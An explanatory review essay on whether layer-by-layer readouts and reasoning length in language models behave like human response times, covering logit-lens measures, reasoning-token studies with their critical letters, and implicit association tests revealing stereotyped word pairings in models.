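Researchers measured difficulty by layer in image models before they did so in language models. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) compared each picture's internal vector with those of the training pictures at every layer, and took the most common label among the 30 most similar. The prediction depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. If the labels after layers 1 to 5 are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, and the network answers "dog", the prediction depth is 4.

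Confusing or mislabelled pictures settled at later layers than typical ones. The average depth was lowest for a set of simple clothing pictures and highest for a set with 100 kinds of object. Each picture settled at a similar depth in networks that started from different random numbers, and the networks learned the pictures that settled early sooner. Belrose and colleagues later found the same link between depth and learning in language models.

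Predictions with a low depth were more often correct, but early settling was a sign of a consistent answer more than of a true one. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different parts of the same data. When the prediction for a picture settled early, nearly all the networks gave the picture the same label, even if that label was wrong. This fits the idea of accessibility well, since what comes readily to a person's mind can also be wrong.

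### Chicago, Springfield and the time to decision

Many people who try to name the capital of Illinois think of Chicago before Springfield. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) looked for something similar in 18 base language models. The models came in three sizes from each of six families and ranged from 124 million to 405 billion parameters. They added two image models for a sixth domain.

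| Domain | Example, with correct and competing answer | Human task |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | Illinois: Springfield, not Chicago | type the answer |
| Capitals, recognition | the same, with both cities shown | choose one of two |
| Animal categories | whale: mammal, not fish | click on a category with a mouse |
| Gender bias | a carpenter who is a grandmother: woman, not man | none |
| Syllogisms | a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion: valid, not invalid | judge the argument |
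| Object recognition | distorted pictures, no set competitor | choose one of 16 |

In the first five domains, they compared such items with others whose wrong answer was not tempting, such as Marseille for the capital of France. At each layer they used the logit lens to get the log-odds of the correct answer over the incorrect one (strictly, of the first token of each):

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{incorrect})$$

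A positive value means that the reading at that layer favours the correct answer. Time to decision is the first layer from which it does so through to the last layer, $L$:

$$\text{TTD} = \min\{\ell : \Delta_k \ge 0 \text{ for every } k \text{ from } \ell \text{ to } L\}$$

If there is no such layer, the time to decision is $L$. The formula in the paper has a maximum where this one has a minimum, including in the revised version of May 2025. Taken literally, the paper's formula would give the last layer for every question that the model gets right. The text describes the point where the consistent preference begins, so Hu and colleagues must have meant the minimum.

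Their other measure, change of mind, records how strongly the reading favoured the wrong answer before the model recovered. If $m$ is the lowest log-odds at any layer, then

$$\text{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \ge 0 \\ \min(0, \Delta_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

An invented model has six layers, with log-odds for Springfield over Chicago of −0.5, −2.0, −1.2, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.8. The values stay positive from layer 4, so the time to decision is 4. Using the maximum, as printed, would give 6. The lowest value is −2.0, at layer 2, where Chicago is about seven times as probable as Springfield. Since the final value is positive, the change of mind is 0 − (−2.0), or 2.0.

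If the last value were −0.4 instead, the time to decision would be 6 and the change of mind 1.6, although Chicago would still be ahead at the end. A high time to decision can therefore mean either a late correct answer or a wrong one, and a positive change of mind does not guarantee that the leading answer changed. Hu and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem in their human data by leaving out wrong answers when they analysed response times.

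Both measures were generally higher when there was a tempting wrong answer, except change of mind for gender bias and syllogisms. On questions about capitals with a tempting big city as the wrong answer, OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the big city in the middle layers and the capital in later ones. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the big city throughout, while the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the capital throughout. Mid-sized models tended to show the most change of mind, even on items without a tempting competitor. The difference in time to decision between the two kinds of item shrank as models got larger, presumably because the questions were too easy for the larger models.

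Word frequency may partly explain the early preference for Chicago, which is a more common word than Springfield. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which early layers favoured common words whatever the context. If that holds here, the logit lens would show an early preference for Chicago even if the model had never associated the city with being a capital. Researchers could check this by measuring the same log-odds after an unrelated opening, such as "My sister lives in", and subtracting them from the original values.

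The gender items come closest to having this control. The profession stays the same, only "grandmother" or "grandfather" changes, and both "woman" and "man" serve as correct answers in both conditions. On these items, a competing stereotype delayed the decision but did not increase switching from the wrong answer to the right one. The evidence that competition makes an answer settle later is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model first settles on the wrong answer.

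### Predicting people's accuracy, response times and mouse paths

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the layers carry information about human difficulty that the final output lacks. For the capitals, they recorded how long people took to answer, how many keys they pressed for each letter of the final answer, and how often they pressed backspace. The data on animals came from an earlier experiment that tracked people's cursor movements. A person who clicks on "mammal" for a whale may first drift towards "fish", and the area between the cursor's path and a straight line measures this detour. Other measures included how often the cursor changed direction and when it accelerated most.

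The baseline regression predicted each human measure from four properties of the final layer: the output's uncertainty and the correct answer's probability, rank, and log-odds over the incorrect answer. Hu and colleagues then added one layer-by-layer measure at a time. Besides time to decision and change of mind, they tried twelve others, such as the total uncertainty over all layers and the layer where uncertainty fell most sharply.

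Many of these additions improved the prediction of accuracy, response times, and the measures of typing and mouse movement, even when the baseline came from the middle layer. But many combinations of model, measure and task explained almost nothing. Larger models predicted people's behaviour better than smaller ones for syllogisms and for recognising capitals, but worse for animal categories.

The regressions accounted for some people being slower than others, but only those for syllogisms also accounted for differences between items. There were only 19 animals, six of them atypical. If a measure happens to be high for two animals that everyone finds hard, it will look informative across thousands of trials, even if it would fail on a new set of animals. With 14 layer-by-layer measures and 18 models to try, some of the improvements are likely to have arisen this way. The consistency across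 tasks makes it improbable that all of them did, but a test on new items would be more convincing.

A measure taken from a model can predict human difficulty without showing what is accessible to the model, as surprisal does with reading time. In this case, though, the same kind of competition that affects people also changed the measure in the model.

### Early layers and fast responses

If layers behave like time, early layers should resemble people's fast responses and late layers their slow ones. Kuribayashi and colleagues' results for self-paced reading and next-word choice, described earlier, match this prediction. Across their 15 human datasets, it was also generally true that early layers fitted how long people looked at a word and later layers fitted the N400.

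The ZuCo data are especially useful because they include eye movements and brain responses recorded from the same people at the same time. With the logit lens, surprisal from the second fifth of the layers fitted the eye movements best, and surprisal from the fourth fifth fitted the N400 best. *Scaling and Context Steer LLMs Along the Same Computational Path* (Raugel et al., 2025) likewise found that deeper layers matched later brain responses, though this depended on model size and context length.

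The pattern has exceptions. Late layers fitted eye movements best in one set of sentences. When Kuribayashi and colleagues added other measures, such as the time spent on a word during a second look, they could no longer confirm a general link between early layers and fast responses. With multilingual models in 13 languages, the best layers also tended to be later than in English.

Later layers also tend to use more context. Surprisal from early layers closely resembled simple statistics about pairs of words, and this resemblance faded with depth. Fast eye movements may match early layers only because both depend on little context, not because layers are otherwise similar to time.

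Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, used layers as a deadline instead. They taught people how neighbouring lights in a chain of five were connected, then asked about every pair. Half of the 162 participants had five seconds for each answer. Prystawski and Goodman expected the limit to hurt mainly the answers about distant lights, which need several steps of reasoning, but accuracy fell for neighbouring lights as well.

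This suggests that people under pressure still reason step by step and make more errors at each step. If the chance of an error is $p$ at each of $n$ steps, and two errors cancel out because each light is either on or off, then the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1 + (1-2p)^n}{2}$$

With $p = 0.1$, accuracy is 90 percent for one step and about 70 percent for four. To model the time pressure, Prystawski and Goodman trained small eight-layer models on the same task and read each step's answer from an earlier layer. This makes the analogy with time closer, because the later layers no longer contribute. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the model always ran through all its layers, and nothing equivalent to pressing a key happened at the layer where the answer settled.

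### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models. For each token, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each layer's logit-lens reading was from the final output. The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The settling depth is the first layer where it is 0.5 or less.

Unlike time to decision, settling depth does not require the reading to stay close to the final output. If the divergences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, the settling depth is 3, even though the divergence rises again at layer 4.

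A deep-thinking token is one that settles in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers, and the deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response. In a 36-layer model, the boundary is layer 31 under the definition but layer 6 under the algorithm printed beside it, so anyone repeating the work would need to check which one the code uses.

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 responses to each question. They sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.683 over 32 combinations of model and test, and was negative in only two. For the best measure based on the model's confidence, the average correlation was 0.605. These correlations are between five group averages, so they are weak evidence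 of how well the ratio predicts whether a single response is correct.

In image models, late settling went with wrong answers, but here more late settling goes with right ones. The two results are not directly comparable, because the ratio here covers every token in a long solution, including words such as "and" and "is", which often settled early. Results of calculations settled late, so a response with more calculation and less filler would have a higher ratio even if each calculation were just as easy for the model.

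Two other results make it harder to interpret the ratio as effort. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 for one model on the science questions, the correlation fell from 0.962 to 0.012. When they used the ratio to choose among responses to problems from one competition, computing it from the first 50 tokens worked about as well as computing it from the whole response (94.7 percent correct versus 94.0 percent). Fifty tokens is barely enough to restate a problem, so the ratio may partly reflect how a response begins.

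One of their examples is closer to priming. In a response whose answer was 13, the token "13" settled late at first and gradually earlier as the model repeated it. If this held across many responses, settling depth would show a repetition effect like the one in people, who recognise a word faster the second time they see it. A single example can't establish that, and the model could simply have copied the number from its own text.

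### One prediction, three different layers

Any fault in the lens affects all these measures. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Lexical Reference Frames* how much the choice of lens can change the result. They gave the 32-layer model OLMo3-7B a text ending in "A review of Boulter's performance in The". The model continued with "Guardian", at a probability of 0.29, ahead of "Times" at 0.22. They read every fourth layer using three methods. "Guardian" was the top word from layer 24 with the logit lens, and from layer 20 with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a layer's vectors affect the later output on average. With their own method, LexFrame, it was the top word from layer 16.

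LexFrame passes the vector through the model's own remaining layers, but limits how often information can move between positions in the text. In the version that found "Guardian" at layer 16, the vector could draw on the earlier words, but those words could no longer exchange information among themselves. The differences were just as large on average. Over 8,128 positions, Gu and colleagues measured how much of the model's depth remained once the reading had settled on the final top word:

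| Method | SmolLM3-3B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3% | 11% |
| Jacobian lens | 9% | 9% |
| LexFrame, no exchange between positions | 58% | 58% |
| LexFrame, one round | 82% | 81% |
| LexFrame, two rounds | 89% | 90% |

With no limit on the exchange, LexFrame would run the rest of the model, and every answer would be "settled" before the first layer. A claim that a model reached a concept early is therefore incomplete unless it names the lens. An early reading shows that the layer holds enough information to produce the answer with the processing that the lens adds. A late reading with the logit lens shows that the answer was not in the form the final step needs until that layer, though the information could have been there well before.

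Comparisons between models are risky for the same reason. Gu and colleagues found that the logit lens drifted further from the model's output as training went on, while LexFrame stayed close to that output. If an answer seems to settle later in one model than in another, the lens may just fit the first model less well.

Comparing two conditions in one model with one lens is safer. It is like having people use the same keys in both halves of an experiment. Suppose that "butter" settles at layer 24 after "bread" and at layer 28 after "doctor". The lens may give a layer that is too late in both conditions, but if it is too late by the same amount, the four-layer difference is still correct.

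The error may not be equal, though. Gu and colleagues showed that the direction in which a vector affects a word's score changes with the context, so a lens with one fixed direction per word and layer will suit some contexts better than others. Halfway through the two models they tested, the average cosine between any such lens's directions and the model's own could be no higher than 0.30 in one model and 0.35 in the other, where 1 is a perfect match. LexFrame reached 0.97 in both. A prime changes the context, so it could change both how well the lens works and how the model processes the target.

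Agreement between lenses helps to rule this out. Hu and colleagues repeated their predictions of human data with the tuned lens, for the models that had one, and got similar results. Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that the lenses mostly agreed, but for one set of N400 recordings the two lenses led to opposite conclusions about whether early or late layers best match the brain's response. The first fifth of the layers fitted best with the logit lens (an improvement of 57.5, compared with 32.3 for the last fifth), and the last fifth fitted best with the tuned lens (37.1, compared with 11.3 for the first).

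The logit lens and the tuned lens are also similar, since both treat every context at a given layer in the same way, so they could agree because they share an error. A difference between conditions would be stronger evidence if it also appeared with a method like LexFrame, which adapts to the context.

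## Does the length of a model's reasoning behave like a reaction time?

Reasoning length is simpler to measure than the layer at which an answer settles, because it only requires counting tokens, provided the reasoning is visible, and doesn't require choosing a lens. There is fairly strong evidence that models reason longer on problems that take people longer to answer. But across attempts at the same problem, people and models can show opposite patterns.

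### Seconds and tokens on the same problems

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compares how long people took on seven kinds of problem with how many reasoning tokens models used on the same kinds. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025. Five other open reasoning models gave similar results.

Two later papers reused much of the data: Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, and Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. (The two Wangs are different people, and this Hu, Yueqing Hu, did not work on the time-to-decision experiments.) Their descriptions give the size of each data set:

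| Task | What the solver does | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words (two tasks) | work out a sum | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | solve a problem in deductive logic | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | combine relations, such as "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | judge causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |
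| ARC puzzles | infer a rule from coloured grids and apply it to a new one | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

Within a task, the correlation between people's average response time on a problem and the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 0.57. Across tasks, the correlation between average time and average length was 0.97. Arithmetic had the shortest response times and reasoning, and the ARC puzzles had the longest, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

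The second number is more striking but less informative, because it rests on seven points that range from short sums to puzzles that people solve by editing a grid on the screen. Many quantities that grow with the size of a task would produce a similar correlation. The correlation of 0.57 comes from problems of the same type, so it is better evidence that reasoning gets longer as problems get harder, although it leaves about two thirds of the variation in response time unexplained.

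### Three letters and three replies

The journal that published the paper, *PNAS*, later printed three critical letters, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) suspected that the length of a model's reasoning is a writing habit picked up in training. They ran six of the tasks on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and varied its reasoning from none to high effort. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. On a set of twelve sums, the model also wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit ones, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that harder problems come with longer worked solutions in the training data. A model could therefore write more on harder problems even if the extra text didn't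 help it solve them.

De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning length is linked to accuracy and does follow the main sources of difficulty in a problem. Hu and Wang tested this on all 168 arithmetic problems with two gpt-oss models. They compared subtraction with addition, problems that need carrying with problems that do not, three numbers with two, and two digits with one. Across two models and two formats, these four contrasts gave 16 comparisons at each of three effort settings. The models reasoned at greater length on the harder problems in all 16 comparisons at low and medium effort and in 15 at high effort.

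Some of these comparisons prove little, since adding three numbers takes more writing than adding two. Carrying is a better test because it adds a step without lengthening the question. It reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's reasoning grew longer in the same pattern. A model that simply wrote more for harder-looking questions would not obviously show this difference. Vankov and colleagues used twelve sums, which may have been too few to show the effect of digits.

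The unchanged accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reasoning models solved practically all the arithmetic problems and more reasoning could not have raised their scores. Still, scores mostly did not fall when Vankov and colleagues switched the reasoning off, which suggests that the model can do without the reasoning tokens on easy problems. Hard problems may be different, since Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that a higher effort setting improved accuracy on the hardest third of a set of questions.

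A model could write more on harder problems both because it learned to and because it needs to. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, notes that developers train many reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no worked solutions to copy. If longer reasoning earns more reward on harder problems, this training alone will link length to difficulty.

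The second letter, by Yueqing Hu, questioned whether the written reasoning reflects the model's computation at all. The reasoning may help the model produce the text that follows without recording how it reaches its answer. De Varda and colleagues answered that the length of the text can match the effort of human thinking even if the text is not faithful. What people say while they solve a problem is also an imperfect record of their thinking.

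Hu's doubt about the text has support. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes work at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30 to 60 percent of the reasoning steps had minimal causal impact on models' answers to mathematics questions. Steps that contribute nothing to the answer are padding, and they add to the length of the reasoning as the time spent pressing a key adds to a person's reaction time. If a model writes 400 needed tokens in both conditions but adds 100 tokens of repetition in one and 300 in the other, the lengths differ by 200 tokens even though both answers required the same work. The text doesn't have to describe the model's reasoning faithfully, as de Varda and colleagues said, but the amount of padding has to stay constant across conditions, and nobody has shown that it does.

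Marin Dujmović, in the third letter, objected that similar behaviour is no evidence of a similar mechanism. He compared a bird and a car, whose behaviour can be correlated (for example, both need longer for a longer trip) although they work quite differently inside. De Varda and colleagues largely accepted this. They claim that people and models both fit their effort to a problem's demands, and that this is worth explaining whatever the mechanisms are.

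Experiments on the model itself are needed to establish what the length of its reasoning measures. A match with human response times cannot establish this, just as it cannot for surprisal or layer depth.

### Changing the effort and changing the training

The gpt-oss models have three reasoning-effort settings. Hu and Wang used them to test whether the match with human response times would improve as the models reasoned more, or peak at medium effort. They left out the ARC puzzles and ran the other six tasks at each setting.

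The correlation between reasoning length and response time was nearly the same at each effort level. Within tasks, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and its average on a transformed scale was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. Across the six tasks, it stayed at about 0.89.

The setting barely changed the length of the reasoning either. For arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same amount at high effort as at low, and for the other tasks the change was small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang say that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting fails to change length. They suggest that the setting works as an upper limit, which the models seldom reach, and that training has already fixed how many tokens each problem gets. That is plausible, but it leaves their main question open. The statistics are also inconclusive, because the data favor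 the hypothesis that effort made no difference by a factor of only about 2.4, and researchers usually ask for at least 3.

Even a setting that worked might not have changed the correlation. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of length and time. If high effort multiplied every length $C$ by the same factor $k$, then

$$\log(kC) = \log k + \log C$$

If a model added the same amount of padding to its reasoning on every problem, or padded all of its reasoning to three times the length, the correlation between reasoning length and human response times would not change. The correlation therefore can't show how much of the reasoning is padding. A better test would have to change the length for some problems more than for others.

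Changing the training had a much larger effect. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the written reasoning of a strong model, the teacher. Yueqing Hu and other colleagues compared the two, and Hu and Wang summarise the result. The average correlation between reasoning length and human response time was 0.64 for teachers trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 for their students, although the students still wrote long reasoning.

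This counts against the simplest form of Vankov and colleagues' explanation. If models matched people only because they had copied long solutions to hard problems, students trained on such solutions should have matched people about as well as their teachers did. The correlation of 0.34 is still above zero, so imitation may account for part of the match. Students are also usually smaller than their teachers, which could explain some of the fall, although size did not predict the match among the models Arthur tested.

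### Longer questions and harder choices

A long question takes people longer to read and may also make a model reason for longer, for instance because it restates the question. Question length alone could therefore make response time and reasoning length rise together. Arthur controlled for this in a task on abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for something. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". People chose whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or his phone had rung during a performance. The phone is the better explanation. Each of the 120 participants answered 40 of the 160 items.

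The length of an item correlated with response time at 0.67, so the control was badly needed. Arthur used a partial correlation, which takes out of both measures whatever item length can predict and correlates what remains. If $x$ is reasoning length, $y$ is response time and $z$ is item length, it equals

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose that reasoning length correlated at 0.5 with both response time and item length. In the experiment, response time and item length correlated at 0.67, so the partial correlation between reasoning length and response time, controlling for item length, would be only 0.26. Item length would account for about half of the original correlation.

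After this control, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. They changed little when Arthur counted only correct answers. Because response times are noisy, no predictor could explain all of their variation. The best model accounted for about 35 percent of the variation that could be explained.

DeepSeek-V3 is the ordinary counterpart of DeepSeek-R1, without the training in reasoning. When V3 was told to think step by step, its output length correlated with response time at 0.20, compared with 0.33 for R1, and the difference could easily be due to chance. On the ARC puzzles, however, Wang found no positive correlation for V3 (−0.05), while five reasoning models had correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. Training in reasoning may therefore matter more for some tasks than for others.

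Arthur also found that one run of a model is a poor measurement, much like one response from one participant. In the main test, the models always picked the most probable token. Arthur then ran three of them 10 or 25 times each, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and averaged the lengths for each item. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B, but only slightly for R1.

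All these experiments measured how hard existing problems were. Davidson instead varied the difficulty deliberately, in a task with no correct answer. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The posts varied in their slurs, swearing, topic, author, replies and number of likes. The choice is easy if only one post contains a serious slur, but if both contain the same slur, people have to compare the other features.

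People took about 31 percent longer over pairs that matched in offensive language, and six reasoning models, among them OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote between 51 and 306 percent more reasoning on the same pairs. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning mentioned secondary details such as replies and likes more often when the slurs were identical, so at least some of the extra text dealt with what made the choice hard. Because Davidson drew the pairs at random from posts of similar length, differences in the length of the question cannot explain much of the effect.

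For single decisions, the correlation between response time and reasoning length was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions within each of the 28 combinations of offensive language. These averages typically cover nearly a thousand decisions each, so most of the noise cancels out. Reasoning length is therefore useful for comparing conditions, but the length of a single piece of reasoning is very weak evidence of how hard that question was.

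### The same problem, attempted twice

Wang distinguishes difficulty registration from deliberation allocation, which a correlation across problems does not separate. Difficulty registration means that harder problems get more work. Deliberation allocation is how an individual or a model distributes further work after encountering the difficulty. For example, two students may both spend more time on hard homework, but one gives up early on the problems they can't solve, while the other keeps trying and still gets them wrong.

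Failed and successful attempts have to be compared on the same problem. Suppose people make ten attempts at an easy puzzle, with nine successes that take two minutes each and one failure after a minute and a half. On a hard puzzle, they have one success after five minutes and nine failures after four minutes each. Failures are quicker than successes on both puzzles, but over all twenty attempts they average 3.75 minutes and successes average 2.3, because most of the failures happen on the hard puzzle.

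Wang therefore used a regression that gives every problem its own baseline:

$$\log t = \alpha + \beta c + \beta_{\text{LRM}}\,(c \times \text{LRM}) + \delta_{\text{agent}} + \gamma_{\text{item}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is response time or reasoning length, $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and LRM is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for a person. The term $\gamma_{\text{item}}$ accounts for the problem's difficulty. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference between people's successes and failures on the same problem, and $\beta_{\text{LRM}}$ is how far the models' difference departs from people's.

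On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27 percent longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, but models' failed attempts used about 26 percent more tokens than their successful ones. These figures come from separate analyses of people and models. In the joint regression, $\beta_{\text{LRM}}$ was −0.66, so the ratio of time or tokens spent on successes to that spent on failures was about half as large for models as for people.

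People seem to fail these puzzles in different ways, some by giving up early and others after a lot of work. The typical person made 16 edits to the grid in the quickest quarter of failures and 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed reasoning contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful reasoning of the same length. Wang suggests that people stop when another step no longer seems worth the effort, whereas training may lead a model to keep going long after further steps have stopped helping.

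The pattern is clearest on the ARC puzzles. The estimates for intuitive reasoning show the same pattern, but the tendency in people was too small to be certain. For relational reasoning, when Wang analysed people and models separately, successes were longer than failures in both. A joint analysis still found a difference between people and models, but each model had made only five to eight errors on the relational tasks.

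The data contain only one attempt per model and puzzle, so comparing a failure with a success on the same puzzle means comparing different models. If R1 failed a puzzle that gpt-oss-120b solved, the puzzle may simply have been harder for R1. Repeated runs of one model on one puzzle would resolve this. The human data have a similar weakness. Without participant identifiers, Wang could not tell whether successes took longer because patient people are both slower and more accurate. The ARC results also come mostly from failures (one model, QwQ-32B, got 380 of 400 wrong), and all six reasoning models date from 2025. Models that fail less often may behave differently.

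*Separable Representations of Task Complexity and Deliberation in Reasoning Language Models* found that a model's internal vectors already encode the complexity of a task before the model writes its first reasoning token. This hints at the same split inside models, since a model could register difficulty at the start and still use its tokens badly afterwards. Anyone using length as a proxy for latency would do better to compare only correct answers, as psychologists usually do with response times. Otherwise a condition that causes more errors will look slower for that reason alone.

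### Difficult is not the same as salient

If a model reasons longer on one set of questions than on another, over many runs and with question length and answer accuracy about equal, we can reasonably conclude that the first set was harder for that model. What made it harder is less clear. *Critical Thinking* (2025) used tasks that amount to following a machine from state to state, and looked for the reasoning length at which a model was most likely to be right. This length grew with the number of moves the model had to follow, but not with the number of states the machine had. Reasoning length of this kind measures steps of work, which is different from how readily the model recalls a single fact.

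A model's reasoning is sometimes longer for a problem with fewer steps. DeepSeek-R1 writes about 300 more tokens when it has to square a number than when it has to add numbers and then square the result, according to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*.

Reasoning length is an even less direct measure of salience, because prominent content can make reasoning either shorter or longer. In Davidson's experiment, both people and models chose quickly when only one of two posts contained a racist slur. When both posts contained the same slur, it was just as prominent but no longer helped to choose between them, and the reasoning tended to be longer. People were slowest when both posts contained no slurs or only mild ones. Reasoning length therefore tracked how well the content distinguished the posts. Treating short reasoning as a sign of salience would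 wrongly suggest that a slur stops being salient when it appears in both posts.

Prominent content can also lengthen reasoning by giving the model more to consider. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested models on choices in which one option was sometimes the default, a well-known way of steering people towards it. Gemini 2.5 Pro used about three times as many reasoning tokens with the default as without it, possibly because it was evaluating the default. The default was salient in the sense used here, since it took priority in the reasoning over other things the model might have written about. A researcher who looked only at the token count might infer instead that something was hard to retrieve. Longer reasoning in an association test could likewise reflect either difficult retrieval or salient content that gave the model more to consider.

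## Can an association test reveal what a model does not report?

An association test can reveal some of what a model does not report. Models that reject stereotypes when asked about them directly often follow the same stereotypes when they pair words. It is much less certain that these pairings resemble the automatic associations psychologists look for in people.

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to test models indirectly. Developers train chat models to give acceptable answers, so a direct question may reveal more about a model's training than about its underlying associations. Companies also keep the internals of many leading models private. Psychologists have long faced both problems with people, and measuring response times is one way around them.

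Clock time is not a useful measure for most language models, so adaptations of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) have instead used the distance between word vectors, the model's choice of words, and the length of its reasoning.

### Distances between word vectors

The earliest version predates chatbots. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used GloVe, a program that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of web text. They treated closeness between two vectors as the counterpart of a fast response. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures this closeness, and it is 1 when they point the same way. For a word $w$, a set of pleasant words $A$ and a set of unpleasant words $B$, the association is

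$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

If "rose" has an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.18 with the unpleasant ones, its association is 0.12. The effect size is the average association of the flowers minus that of the insects, divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all the flowers and insects.

For flowers and insects, the effect size was 1.50, and in the original experiment with people it was 1.35. The two numbers are not comparable, because the first depends on how much words differ from each other and the second on how much people do. Caliskan and colleagues also reproduced human biases about race and gender.

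These results show that ordinary text contains the associations, so a program can learn them without anyone stating them. But the test uses fixed vectors, which perform no task, and associations do not compete to produce a response. In psychologists' terms for memory, the test is better evidence that an association is available (stored) than that it is accessible (readily retrieved). The test also cannot measure how later training changes a chat model's behaviour.

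### Choosing between Julia and Ben

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a test that needs only a model's written answers. They gave the model a shuffled list of words such as "wedding", "office", "parents" and "salary" and told it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The prompt did not mention gender or stereotypes.

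The score compares how often each name goes with the words that fit the stereotype:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{Julia, home})}{N(\text{Julia, all})} + \frac{N(\text{Ben, work})}{N(\text{Ben, all})} - 1$$

Here $N$ counts the words that the model paired with a name. A score of 1 means that every pairing followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means that every pairing went against it. In one answer, GPT-4 chose between "girl" and "boy" for seven science subjects and seven humanities subjects. It gave "girl" to five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

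(The paper's own worked example divides by the number of words in each list, not by the number that each name received. The two methods agree when both names receive equally many words, but otherwise they can differ slightly.)

Before running this test, Bai and colleagues checked GPT-4 on existing measures of explicit bias and found almost none. When a question about two people gave too little information to decide, the model correctly said so 98 percent of the time. But in one typical answer on the word test, it paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black". Across eight models from 2023 and 2024 and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, the average score was reliably above zero, and 19 of the stereotypes showed a consistent bias. Larger models tended to score higher. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found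 the same contrast in seven somewhat newer models, which showed no bias when asked explicitly but in most categories paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

The two kinds of test differ in more than directness. GPT-4 could answer the explicit questions by saying that it did not know, but on the word test it had to choose a name. A model that always writes the more probable name would get the maximum score even if its preference were only 51 to 49 for every word. The score therefore measures how consistently a model leans one way, whereas the difference in response times in the human test also gives at least a rough measure of how strongly a person does. Where a model's probabilities are available, comparing those of the two names would give a more graded measure.

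Bai and colleagues found direct evidence that the format matters. In a second test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Its decisions were less biased when it wrote a profile of only one person and answered a yes-or-no question. The preference mostly appeared only when GPT-4 compared two people, even though both questions asked for a decision and neither asked for the model's opinion of women.

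The association scores also predicted these decisions. A one-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. If the model discriminated half the time at a score of 0, it would discriminate about 73 percent of the time at a score of 1. Scores based on word vectors predicted the decisions less well, but the vectors came from separate OpenAI models because GPT-4's own are not public.

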